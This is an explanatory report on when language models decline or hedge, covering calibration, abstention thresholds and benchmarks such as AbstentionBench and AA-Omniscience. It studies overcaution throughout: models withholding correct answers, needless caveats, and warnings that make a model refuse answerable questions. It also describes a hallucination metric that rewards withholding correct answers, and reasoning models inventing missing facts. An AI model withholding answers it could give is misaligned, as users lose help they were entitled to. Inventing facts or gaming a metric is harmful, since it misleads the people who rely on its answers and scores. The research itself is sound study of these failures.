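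People can also learn to ignore hedges. For the hypothetical model with 95% accuracy, about nine in ten hedged answers are correct, so a regular user might reasonably start skipping over "I think". The user would then have no warning when a hedged answer was wrong.

Yona and colleagues (2026) argue that a hedge can apply to just one date or one line of code without weakening the whole reply. They are responding to developers who may worry that users prefer confident replies and will see constant hedging as incompetence.

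Liu and colleagues have some evidence that people prefer one style of hedging to another. Human raters compared replies written under MetaFaith prompts with replies from models that had simply been told to express uncertainty. They preferred the MetaFaith replies 83% of the time and agreed closely with one another. Because both sets of replies came from models asked to express uncertainty, the result doesn't show whether people prefer hedged answers to plain ones. It also doesn't show whether the raters would have relied on the right answers.

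Readers also interpret the same hedging phrase in widely different ways, and experts often differ from the public, as Cerda-Mardini and colleagues note. "Likely" might suggest a 60% chance to one person and 85% to another. If λ is 3, the abstention threshold is 75%, so the first person would reject the answer and the second would accept it.

Numbers avoid that ambiguity, though people often misinterpret them too. When Eikema and colleagues trained a version of OLMo 2 13B to predict its confidence as a number, it scored 0.81 on PopQA, slightly above the 0.78 for words. They suggest that an application could keep the number and translate it into a phrase the user would understand correctly.

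## Why a good abstention threshold is hard to set

If every answer came with an accurate probability of being correct, a model could follow Chow's rule by comparing that probability with the threshold for the user's λ. In practice, the probabilities are often wrong, and λ varies from user to user.

Here are ten invented answers, six of them correct. The last row lowers the confidence of each correct answer by 25 points.

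| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Original confidence (%) | 95 | 92 | 88 | 84 | 72 | 66 | 58 | 35 | 20 | 10 |
| Underconfident version (%) | 70 | 67 | 63 | 59 | 47 | 66 | 33 | 35 | 20 | 10 |

The original scores imply 6.2 correct answers, close to the true number. The next table applies thresholds of 50%, which suits λ = 1, and 80%, which suits λ = 4.

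| Scores | Threshold | Correct answers kept | Errors avoided | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 5 |
| Original | 80% | 4 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 4 |
| Underconfident | 50% | 4 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 3 |
| Underconfident | 80% | 0 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0 |

Each threshold does well for its own penalty with the original scores. When the scores are lowered, the thresholds still match the penalties and the model still has six correct answers, but it over-abstains at the 80% threshold, withholding all six, only because it is underconfident.

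A developer who noticed this could lower the threshold. At λ = 1, a threshold of 40% would raise the score from 3 to 4, but no threshold would bring it back to 5, because the wrong answer F now ranks above four correct ones. If all ten confidence scores had dropped by the same amount, their order would have stayed the same and a lower threshold would have fully fixed the problem.

### Scores that bunch together

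Even well-calibrated scores can lead to over-abstention if they don't separate answers that are likely to be correct from those that are less likely. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly and a 65% chance on each of another 50, but can't tell the two groups apart. It gives all 100 answers a confidence of 80%, which is perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 85%, it withholds every answer, including about 47 correct ones from the first group.

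Terven and colleagues saw something similar with Qwen3-14B, an open model. They had the model answer 2,000 TriviaQA questions and then asked it whether each answer was true. They converted its probability of saying "True" into a confidence score, which they rescaled using 500 other questions. A threshold of 65% let through 40.2% of the answers, and 23.0% of those were wrong. A threshold of 85% let through two of the 2,000 answers, both correct.

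A separate copy of the model, trained on 8,000 examples to recognise correct answers, released 20.9% of the same answers at the 85% threshold. About 370 of these were correct and 47 were wrong, an error rate of 11.3%. The earlier filter had withheld hundreds of correct answers because its scores were too close together to separate them from wrong ones.

The filter's results barely changed when it could use more data for the rescaling (the selector's 8,000 training labels), because rescaling a single score can't change the order of the answers.

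Strict grading can also make confidence scores too low. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 replies, chosen to cover a range of cases, and found 40 correct ones that the automatic grader had marked wrong because they didn't match the answer key. A filter fitted to such labels learns to assign too little confidence to correct answers.

### Moving to a new subject

Terven and colleagues then applied the scores they had calibrated on TriviaQA to Natural Questions. At the 65% threshold, the filter released 21.2% of the answers, and 63.2% of those were wrong, when at most 35% should have been. The selector did better, with 45.7% of its released answers wrong, but its average score across the two thresholds was still lower than if it had declined everything.

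In this case the filter answered too often because the new questions were harder. Moving from harder questions to easier ones would probably cause over-abstention. A filter fitted to Natural Questions would assign answers with these raw scores about a 37% chance of being right. On TriviaQA, it would withhold answers that are right about 77% of the time.

### What permission to abstain does

Many developers don't set a threshold. They only tell the model that it may say "I don't know", which leaves the threshold up to the model.

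Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any abstention training. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, 2026) ran a similar test on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, using 1,000 SimpleQA questions converted to multiple choice. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (*Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, 2026) added an "I don't know" option to MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. The table gives r, the number of correct answers lost per error avoided, and its random baseline.

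| Model and test | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | r | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 66.8 → 50.0 | 33.1 → 17.0 | 1.04 | 2.02 |
| Llama-3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 80.6 → 65.3 | 19.5 → 14.4 | 3.00 | 4.13 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 66.8 → 53.9 | 33.2 → 20.8 | 1.04 | 2.01 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 40.3 → 31.1 | 59.7 → 38.6 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 63.7 → 30.0 | 36.3 → 13.4 | 1.47 | 1.75 |
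| Granite-3.3-2B, MedMCQA | 46.8 → 44.8 | 53.2 → 48.6 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | 67.5 → 65.4 | 32.5 → 27.3 | 0.40 | 2.08 |

When Llama was allowed to abstain on MMLU, it gave 16.8 fewer correct answers and 16.1 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. At λ = 1 these changes nearly cancelled out, and the score fell from 33.7 to 33.0. The model chose which answers to withhold better than chance, since about 51% of them would have been right, compared with 67% of all its answers. On ARC-Challenge, where it made few errors to begin with, it lost three correct answers for each error it avoided.

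The two MedMCQA models lost much less. However, Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of two or three points could be chance.

GPT-4o lost more than half of its correct answers, partly because of the prompt. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option and the advice that it is "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had a correct option. With the same prompt, Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4% of the questions, so a single instruction can set very different thresholds in different models.

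Kumaran and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's threshold by comparing its abstentions with the confidence it had shown when forced to answer. It was equally likely to answer or decline at about 77% confidence, which corresponds to λ = 3.3. The shift from declining to answering was gradual, and their fitted curve implies that GPT-4o would decline about three in ten questions at 95% confidence and answer about two in ten at 50%.

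When GPT-4o was forced to answer, its confidence ranked a correct answer above a wrong one in nine out of ten pairs (an AUROC of 0.90). Yet when it could abstain, the accuracy of the answers it gave rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Most of the unnecessary losses therefore came from how the model used its confidence.

The same team raised and lowered the confidence of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, by adding a "confidence" direction to its activations or subtracting it. They attribute about two-thirds of the effect on abstention to confidence shifting between the real answers and the option to abstain, and about a quarter to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The intervention changed how often the model answered, but did little to improve its choice of which questions to answer. As the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, the accuracy of those answers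 fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Compared with the least cautious setting, the most cautious one produced about 30 fewer correct answers and 29 fewer errors per hundred questions.

#### Stronger warnings and written reasoning

Madhusudhan and colleagues compared mild and severe warnings about mistakes on models from 2023 and 2024. On answerable questions about Carnatic music, GPT-4 Turbo's share of correct answers fell as the warnings became more severe, from 48.0% with no warning to 42.6% with the mild one and 38.4% with the severe one.

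A smaller model, Mistral 7B, was less cautious with the severe warning than with the mild one. On 500 answerable questions about well-known and obscure entities, the mild warning cut its correct answers from 422 to 245, while the severe warning cut them only to 409. The published rates imply that the mild warning prevented only about 26 errors, so the model lost roughly seven correct answers for each error avoided. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that smaller models have trouble following the longer instruction. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that stronger wording produces more caution.

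Asking for written reasoning before the answer worked better than the warning. On the answerable Carnatic questions, without a warning, it reduced GPT-4 Turbo's correct answers from about 216 to 181 and its errors from about 199 to 90. That is 0.32 correct answers lost per error avoided, whereas abstaining at random would have lost 1.09. The mild warning had done no better than chance on these questions. On MMLU, reasoning raised the share of correct answers from 77.0% to 80.8%. Working through a question seems to have helped the model separate answers it could support from those it couldn't, while the warning only made it answer less often.

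### Changing the penalty during training

A developer can also try to set the threshold through the training reward. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0 to 20. The task was to solve Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out who is lying from what each character says.

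With no penalty (λ = 0), the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. A penalty of 1 was enough to bring errors below 2%. They stayed below 2% at penalties of 2 and 5, and at all three settings the model declined far more hard puzzles than easy ones. Errors were below 1% at λ = 10, but at λ = 20 the model declined every puzzle, so it gave no correct answers either.

The model's caution also depended on how long it was trained. With λ = 10, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles about 80 steps into training, but only about 10% by step 300. Stopping around step 80 would have produced a severely over-cautious model.

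#### One model for users with different stakes

Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Three of the models would earn the following scores, in points per hundred questions, for users with different penalties.

| Penalty in training | Correct / wrong / declined (%) | Score for a user with λ = 1 | Score for a user with λ = 10 |
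|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 / 11.4 / about 0 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6 / 6.3 / about 6 | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | about 63 / 2.8 / 34.4 | 60 | 35 |

Raising the training penalty from 0 to 1 lost about one correct answer for every five errors avoided. Raising it from 1 to 10 lost about seven correct answers for every error avoided. The second increase benefits a user for whom one error cancels out ten correct answers (λ = 10), but a user with λ = 1 would lose 21 points per hundred questions. Both preferences are reasonable, so no single setting suits both users.

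Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on penalties that varied from question to question and appeared in the prompt. It abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained with the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better overall. The researchers suggest that the changing penalties acted partly as random noise during training.

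#### How sharply behaviour changes

Jha and colleagues instead varied the reward for abstaining, *a*. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. If *p* is the probability of being correct, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when *p* − (1 − *p*) > *a*, so the threshold is (1 + *a*)/2. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of MedMCQA questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined.

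| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

When the threshold rose by 12.5 points, the share of questions Granite declined rose from 7% to 78%. Qwen changed much more gradually. Jha and colleagues conclude that larger models better tolerate rewards for abstaining, but accuracy could also explain the difference. Granite gets about half of these questions right, so a threshold of 50% falls in the middle of its range and may make it decline many questions at once. The two models also come from different developers.

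Evidence from a single model family doesn't settle the question of size either. Terven and colleagues had earlier trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters, but gave only the smaller one preliminary fine-tuning. They caution against treating differences between the two as estimates of the effect of size.

How often a model abstains after training can depend more on its starting point than on the abstention reward. On MATH problems, Granite trained with an abstention reward of −0.25 never abstained, probably because it had rarely said "I don't know" beforehand, so training had almost no abstentions to reinforce. When it was first fine-tuned on "I don't know" labels, training with the same reward led it to decline 81.2% of the problems. On MedMCQA, similar preliminary training had the opposite effect, keeping the abstention rate between 4% and 8% as the reward rose from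 −0.5 to 0.1.

Terven and colleagues point out one reason a penalty may have little effect. In their scheme, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 − τ, a wrong answer −τ and an abstention 0, where τ is the threshold. If all eight replies to a question are answers, raising τ from 0.65 to 0.85 lowers every reward by 0.2 and leaves the differences between them unchanged. The penalty can influence the choice between answering and abstaining only when the replies include both.

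Their own attempt to tie the reward to the requested threshold helped in two training runs and hurt in the third, so they could not tell whether the change was useful.

### When retrieved documents don't help

Searching for documents gives a model another source of answers, but also another reason to decline. Suppose someone asks when the Suez Canal opened and the search returns three passages about the Panama Canal. The passages don't support an answer, but the model may still be able to give the correct date from its training.

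*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that when every retrieved document is irrelevant, models tend to refuse questions they could have answered correctly. A model that declines whenever the passages lack the answer treats questions it could answer from its training the same way as questions it could not.

Whether the documents given to a model are sufficient to answer a question is separate from whether the model can answer it. The model rarely has a good reason to decline when the documents are sufficient, but when they aren't, the right choice depends on what the model knows and what the user wants. For example, a company may want answers only from its own handbook, in which case the model is right to decline a question the handbook doesn't cover, even if it remembers something relevant. A test for over-abstention needs a rule on whether answers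 from memory count, and should include the same questions with and without the documents.

The study found that in-context fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples that include retrieved passages, can reduce the excess refusals. But better refusal behaviour didn't necessarily bring better calibration or more correct answers. The researchers also combined a model trained to refuse with a separate rule based on its uncertainty, and report that this improved the overall quality of its answers.

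### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose that tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in their instructions, so that the model and the grader use the same threshold. This makes a test fairer, but it helps users only if models adjust when they abstain based on the stated penalty.

Most of the evidence suggests that models barely change how often they abstain when the penalty for a wrong answer changes. Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 commercial and open models on school mathematics, medical and science questions, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 for a wrong answer. The models typically declined less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong, even when the penalty was so high that answering was worthwhile only with a 99% chance of being right. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in ten models with penalties from 0.1 to 100. Telling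 the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

These models answered too readily, so the tests don't measure over-abstention. But a model that ignores a high penalty may well ignore a low one too. If so, a developer couldn't rely on getting a cautious model to answer more by telling it that wrong guesses carry no penalty.

Stating the threshold as a percentage means the model doesn't have to convert it from λ, but results vary. When Terven and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B thresholds of 65% and 85%, it still answered 79.4% of TriviaQA questions on average and got 42.9% of those wrong. In Moon's experiment, abstention hardly changed between thresholds of 50% and 90%.

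Kumaran and colleagues had more success. They told models to choose an answer, privately rate their confidence in it, and give the answer only if the rating exceeded a stated threshold. Both the threshold and the models' confidence strongly predicted whether they declined to answer. Declining here meant asking an all-knowing model for advice, which may have made it a more natural choice.

Even this method depended on the prompt's wording. With the original prompt, Gemma 3 27B declined fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tested 20 paraphrases written by another model and used one that made Gemma decline everything at a threshold of 100%. A stated threshold can work, but a developer needs to test it on the particular model.

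An application can also apply the threshold itself. Wang and colleagues asked each model for its confidence and withheld any answer whose confidence fell below the abstention threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this raised the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. All ten still scored below zero, the score for declining every question, because their stated confidence was too high. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence, for example, averaged 91% and differed from its accuracy by an average of 84 points. Because the questions were so hard, the test also shows little about whether the rule preserves correct answers.

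### Recalibrating for each subject

If confidence scores fail on a new subject, a developer can refit them using questions from that subject. Terven and colleagues needed 500 questions with known answers to calibrate their scores on TriviaQA. They didn't refit the scores for Natural Questions, but they note that an earlier system for predicting errors, by Kamath and colleagues, benefited from examples outside its main subject.

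Recalibration would correct scores that are too high or too low overall, which would prevent the kind of over-abstention in the ten-question example, but it can't make the scores better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On Natural Questions, the filter's AUROC was only 0.65, so recalibrated scores would mostly cluster around the model's average accuracy, which was low. The filter would avoid its earlier losses, but only by abstaining on nearly every question.

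The selector's ranking was better, with an AUROC of 0.79, so recalibration could help more. An application would still need to identify the subject of each question and collect new answers when the questions or the model changed.

### Passing declined questions to another model

An abstention does less harm if another model then tries the question. Mohamadi and colleagues arranged their specialists in a cascade, starting with the most cautious:

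1. Ask the model trained with λ = 10.
2. If it declines, ask the models trained with λ = 5, 2, 1 and 0 in turn.
3. Return the first answer that any of them gives.

On MATH, the cascade that stopped after the λ = 1 model answered 88.5% of problems correctly and 6.9% incorrectly, using 1.53 queries per problem. It matched the λ = 0 model's share of correct answers with about 40% fewer errors. But the λ = 1 model alone answered 87.6% correctly and 6.3% incorrectly. Scored at λ = 1, the cascade gets 81.7 points and the single model 81.4, so the extra models add very little.

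Letting the λ = 0 model answer whatever remained added 1.4 correct answers and 3.1 errors per hundred problems, which is worthwhile only if λ is below about 0.46. For a user with λ = 10, even the shorter cascade scores only 20 points, against 35 for the most cautious model alone. The last model in a cascade needs a threshold that suits the user, or its errors will cancel the benefit of the earlier models' abstentions.

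Asking the same model again can also recover answers. On the puzzles, the λ = 1 model got 77.5% right and declined 19.5% on a single attempt. When Mohamadi and colleagues kept asking after each abstention, up to 64 times, it got 92.5% right and declined 0.5%. Retrying added about 15 correct answers and about four errors per hundred puzzles, so the model could have solved most of the puzzles it first declined.

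Asking a model the same question repeatedly lowers its effective threshold for answering. If it declines a question on 70% of attempts, there is an 83% chance that it will answer at least once in five. This helps when another attempt at reasoning can find the solution. But if the model has forgotten a date, further attempts may only produce a guess, and specialists trained from the same base model are likely to have the same knowledge gaps.

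## How cautious current models are, and what they lose by it

Most experiments so far have used small open models that researchers trained or prompted to abstain. It is less clear that commercial models abstain too much. In the large public tests of 2025, their usual mistake was answering questions they should have declined. The leading models of 2026 vary much more, and one leaves about half the questions on a hard factual test unanswered or only partly answered.

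### Answering questions that have no answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. (Pan and colleagues counted 31 test sets, probably because they scored subsets separately.) Each question has a label that says whether a model should abstain. The ones it should decline fall into six groups:

- nobody knows the answer, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics
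- the question rests on a false premise, such as whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the accompanying text lacks a necessary fact
- the user's meaning is unclear, as in "when is the last time we missed the ncaa tournament?"

For the math and science questions, the team made copies of existing problems and deleted everything before the final question, so each problem appears both in full and without the facts needed to solve it.

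The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines. Qwen2.5 32B had the highest average, 71%, followed by GPT-4o at 69%. Size made almost no difference, since Llama 3.1 scored 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion.

Recall was much lower in two open models that developers had trained further to reason at length before answering.

| Original model → reasoning version | Accuracy on answerable questions (%) | Unanswerable questions declined (%) |
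|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill | 78 → 81 | 66 → 46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B → s1.1 | 75 → 80 | 71 → 43 |

Kirichenko and colleagues report an average fall of 24%, meaning 24 percentage points, so the models lost about a third of the justified abstentions they started with. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy on the math and science sets, but its abstention recall stayed flat or fell. The model often expressed doubt in its written reasoning but left it out of the final answer, and on some math problems it invented the missing facts.

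Other reasoning models showed smaller effects. OpenAI's o1 had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's. In the Tülu 3 models, reinforcement learning on checkable answers lowered recall by only one or two points. The large drops may therefore be partly due to how those two open models learned to reason.

The medical results were the worst. MediQ consists of multiple-choice questions about patients, and the team removed every detail about the patient from half of them. Recall was close to zero, so the models nearly always picked a diagnosis or treatment for someone they knew nothing about. (The format may have encouraged this, because a list of options invites a choice.)

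All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their results don't show how current ones behave.

### What high precision can hide

Kirichenko and colleagues checked for needless abstention by measuring precision, the share of a model's abstentions that fell on questions it should have declined. Precision was close to 100% for most models on most datasets, and they conclude that models rarely over-abstain. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall, the share of questions models should have declined that they did decline, without a significant loss of precision.

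Precision depends heavily on the share of unanswerable questions in a test. Suppose a model abstains with 70% recall and 95% precision on a test of 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions. It declines 70 questions correctly and about 4 by mistake. If the same model then faces 1,000 everyday questions, of which only 50 are unanswerable, at the same rates it declines 35 of those 50 and about 35 of the other 950, so half of its abstentions are mistakes. Even a 4% rate of needless abstention can therefore account for much of the abstention that users see.

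The benchmark is also a weak test of whether models withhold facts they know. Many of its answerable questions come with a passage or a complete math problem, so the model has little need for memory. There was some over-abstention where memory did matter. Further training of Tülu 3 8B lowered its precision on questions whose answers might have changed, so a larger share of its abstentions fell on questions whose answers had not changed.

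The grading may make precision look better than it is. A small Llama model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and its prompt included the label for whether the tested model should have abstained. When that label was "should not abstain", the grader may have been more likely to classify a heavily hedged reply as an answer. The grader agreed with human labels 88% of the time, but this doesn't show which way the label biased its errors. The definition of abstention was also broad and included replies that expressed enough uncertainty or offered several perspectives.

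*AbstentionBench* gives strong evidence that the models of its time answered too many unanswerable questions, and weaker evidence that they rarely withheld facts they knew.

### Factual tests, from guessing to declining

Questions with a definite answer are a better guide to over-abstention. OpenAI published an early comparison in 2025 when it announced Kalai and colleagues' work on hallucination. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The "thinking" version of GPT-5-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%.

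GPT-5-mini, the more cautious model, gave 2 fewer correct answers and 49 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than o4-mini. That is 0.04 correct answers lost per error avoided, compared with 0.32 for abstaining at random. Because these are different models, the ratio doesn't measure how many correct answers GPT-5-mini lost through caution. It might have answered more questions correctly than o4-mini if it had abstained less. GPT-5-mini was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, so at λ = 1 it would have scored slightly higher by declining them all.

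Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, released a broader test that November. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. It uses the scoring rule with λ = 1, so scores run from −100 to 100.

At launch, even the leading models scored only slightly above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed the lead of Anthropic's models to their low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI's and xAI's models mainly to higher accuracy. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models had a positive score once the benchmark included Gemini 3 Pro, which led with 13 points. The other 36 would have scored at least as well by declining every question.

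Some commercial models were already declining to answer many questions. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) ranked 15 models on FACTS, a suite of factuality tests, and none was more than 70% accurate overall. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45% of the questions it had to answer from memory, and that Claude models hedged much more than others. The 45% figure doesn't measure how many of the declined questions Claude would have got right.

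#### Models with nearly the same accuracy

Models that give about the same number of correct answers can differ greatly in how often they guess. The table uses scores that Artificial Analysis published for the first version of AA-Omniscience. The share of wrong answers is the share of correct ones minus the score, and each figure could be off by about a point because of rounding.

| Model | Score | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Unanswered or partly answered (%) |
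|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 16 | 56 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57 | 37 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 | 55 | 22 | 23 |

Per hundred questions, Gemini 3 Pro's successor gave about 1 fewer correct answer and about 18 fewer errors than Gemini 3 Pro. That is roughly 0.06 correct answers lost per error avoided, compared with 1.4 for random abstention. Most of the research methods lost far more correct answers per error avoided, so greater caution doesn't have to come with a visible loss of correct answers.

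Gemini 3.1 Pro may still have lost correct answers that a comparison with the older model would not show. Like GPT-5-mini, it may have been able to answer more questions correctly than the older model but abstained on the extra ones.

### The latest scores

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the test in October 2026. It has 3,000 questions, some of them new, and leaves out earlier questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns that version 1.1 scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

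Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows two very different ways to do well. Claude Fable 5.1, at its highest effort setting, is the most accurate model. It answers 68% of questions correctly and scores 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures are enough to estimate roughly how each model's replies divide into correct answers, errors and abstentions, and how the models would score for users who penalize errors differently.

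| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Unanswered or partly answered (%) | Score at λ = 0.25 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 63 | 46 | −20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 57 | 54 | 40 |

Per hundred questions, Carbon gives about 9 fewer correct answers than Fable and about 17 fewer wrong ones, so the two score equally when λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, is roughly 0.5. Fable is better for users with a lower penalty, such as those who can easily check answers, and Carbon is better for everyone above that point. By λ = 4, Fable scores worse than a model that answers nothing.

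About 93% of Carbon's definite answers are right, compared with 76% of Fable's. Carbon's average is well above the 50% threshold for λ = 1, possibly because it declines many questions it has a better-than-even chance of answering correctly. But the average could also be this high if Carbon either knows a fact well or has almost no idea, with few cases in between.

Gemini 4 Argon goes further, with the lowest hallucination rate of all, 4%. Its score isn't among the three highest, so it can't be above 46. Argon therefore gets at most about 49% of the questions right and leaves roughly half or more unanswered or partly answered. Compared with Carbon, it gives up at least three correct answers for each error it avoids. The two models may differ in knowledge as well as caution, but a user with λ = 1 gets less from Argon than from Carbon on this test.

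The strongest current evidence of heavy caution in a commercial model therefore comes from one of the newest models. Such caution is also new among leading models, because a year earlier most of those tested would have scored higher by answering fewer questions.

### A hallucination rate that rewards silence

Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

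The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, so it differs from both the share of all questions a model gets wrong and the share of its answers that are wrong. Out of every 100 questions, there were 32 that Fable didn't get right, and it gave a wrong answer to 22 of those. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 69%, although it is wrong on 22% of all questions and about 24% of those it answers.

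The measure helps show what a model does when it lacks the answer. The rate falls, as it should, when a model replaces a wrong answer with "I don't know", but it also falls when the model withholds a correct answer.

Suppose a model answers 60 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines 20. Its hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus declined questions, is 20/40, or 50%. If it then declines 20 of the questions it had answered correctly, the rate falls to 20/60, or 33%. The model appears to hallucinate less, even though it makes as many errors as before and gives a third fewer correct answers.

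At one point, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed on the first version of the test was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that can't store nearly as many facts as the largest ones. Its low rate means that it seldom gave a wrong answer when it failed to give a right one, but doesn't show how much it knew.

Developers who want a good ranking may feel this incentive. Artificial Analysis also publishes an overall Intelligence Index, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and the complement of the hallucination rate for 5%. With C for the share of correct answers and H for the hallucination rate, the test contributes

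10C + 5(1 − H)

points out of a possible 15. Fable's contribution is about 8.4. If it declined one question in every hundred that it currently gets right, the accuracy part would fall by 0.1 and the hallucination part would rise by about 0.1, so the total would hardly change. Carbon makes few errors, so it would gain almost nothing from the second part and would lose most of the 0.1. For a model that guesses a lot, then, the Index puts almost no price on withholding an occasional correct answer.

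The main AA-Omniscience score doesn't have this flaw. Each withheld correct answer costs one point per hundred questions, whatever the model does elsewhere.

### What the scores can't show about withheld knowledge

Carbon left about 37% of questions unanswered or partly answered, but its published results don't show how many of those it could have answered correctly. Artificial Analysis asks each question once and lets the model decline, so there are no forced answers or repeated samples to estimate this from.

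Abstention rates also depend on the choice of questions. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that most strong models had come to answer easily, where an abstention would most clearly be a mistake. A model that declines a third of this test might decline almost nothing that an ordinary user asks, or it might also decline some easy questions that the test no longer contains.

The scores also don't measure excessive hedging. The grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted, and no category records whether a correct answer came with so many warnings that a reader would doubt it.

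OpenAI's Model Spec, its public guidance on how its models should behave, ranks a hedged correct answer below a confident one and above no answer. It also advises models to mention uncertainty when, and only when, it would or should affect what the user does. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 lists needless caveats among the familiar failures of an overcautious assistant. Both companies therefore regard unnecessary hedging as a fault, but neither document sets a threshold for how confident a model should be before it answers. Fable's willingness to guess and Carbon's reluctance could both be consistent with these rules.

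### What an unanswered question costs

AbstentionBench and AA-Omniscience evaluate only the model's reply. They don't measure what the user does next, such as looking up the answer, asking a colleague or giving up on the tool, so they can't show how much useful work is lost. Some tests of professional work come closer because they count an omission as a failure.

Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark of 120 tasks from the legal AI company Harvey. The work must meet every criterion on a checklist, and a single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero. If a lawyer needs the date of a contract, the work fails whether the model omits the date or gets it wrong. Artificial Analysis also runs a medical test of questions about long patient records, in which an answer must be complete and contain nothing that contradicts the record.

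These scoring rules amount to λ = 0 for a required fact, because omitting it and getting it wrong both score zero. This overstates the case against omitting a fact, since a gap in a legal document is easier to notice than a false date. But the rules do reflect that an incomplete answer in such work may be useless until someone finishes it.

#### Time spent checking

A correct answer can save time even for someone who checks everything. Suppose that looking up a fact from scratch takes five minutes, while confirming a suggested answer takes one. If the model abstains, the user spends five minutes. If it answers with probability p of being correct, the user spends one minute checking and, when the answer turns out to be wrong, another five on the full search. The expected time is

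1 + 5(1 − p) minutes,

which is less than five whenever p is above 20%. For this user, a model that waits until it is 80% or 90% sure withholds many answers that would have helped.

The calculation changes if checking a wrong answer takes as long as the full search, or if the user sometimes skips the check. It also depends on whether the model can search the web. Hacks/Hackers, which writes for journalists, notes that the models in the FACTS tests were 60% to 84% accurate with web search and did much worse from memory, and suggests that newsrooms use models with search by default. A model that looks up a fact it is unsure of instead of declining to answer spares the user most of the extra work.

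#### When silence does harm

A wrong answer usually does more harm than a missing one, especially in medicine and law, and the error penalty λ is meant to account for this. But the usual scoring rule also assumes that abstaining does no harm, which isn't always true.

Let s be the points lost when the user gets no answer. Answering is then better than abstaining when

p − λ(1 − p) > −s,

which gives a new threshold:

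p > (λ − s)/(1 + λ).

If abstaining does no harm, s = 0 and this is the ordinary threshold. The more harm abstaining does, the lower the threshold, and if abstaining is as harmful as a wrong answer, the model should always answer.

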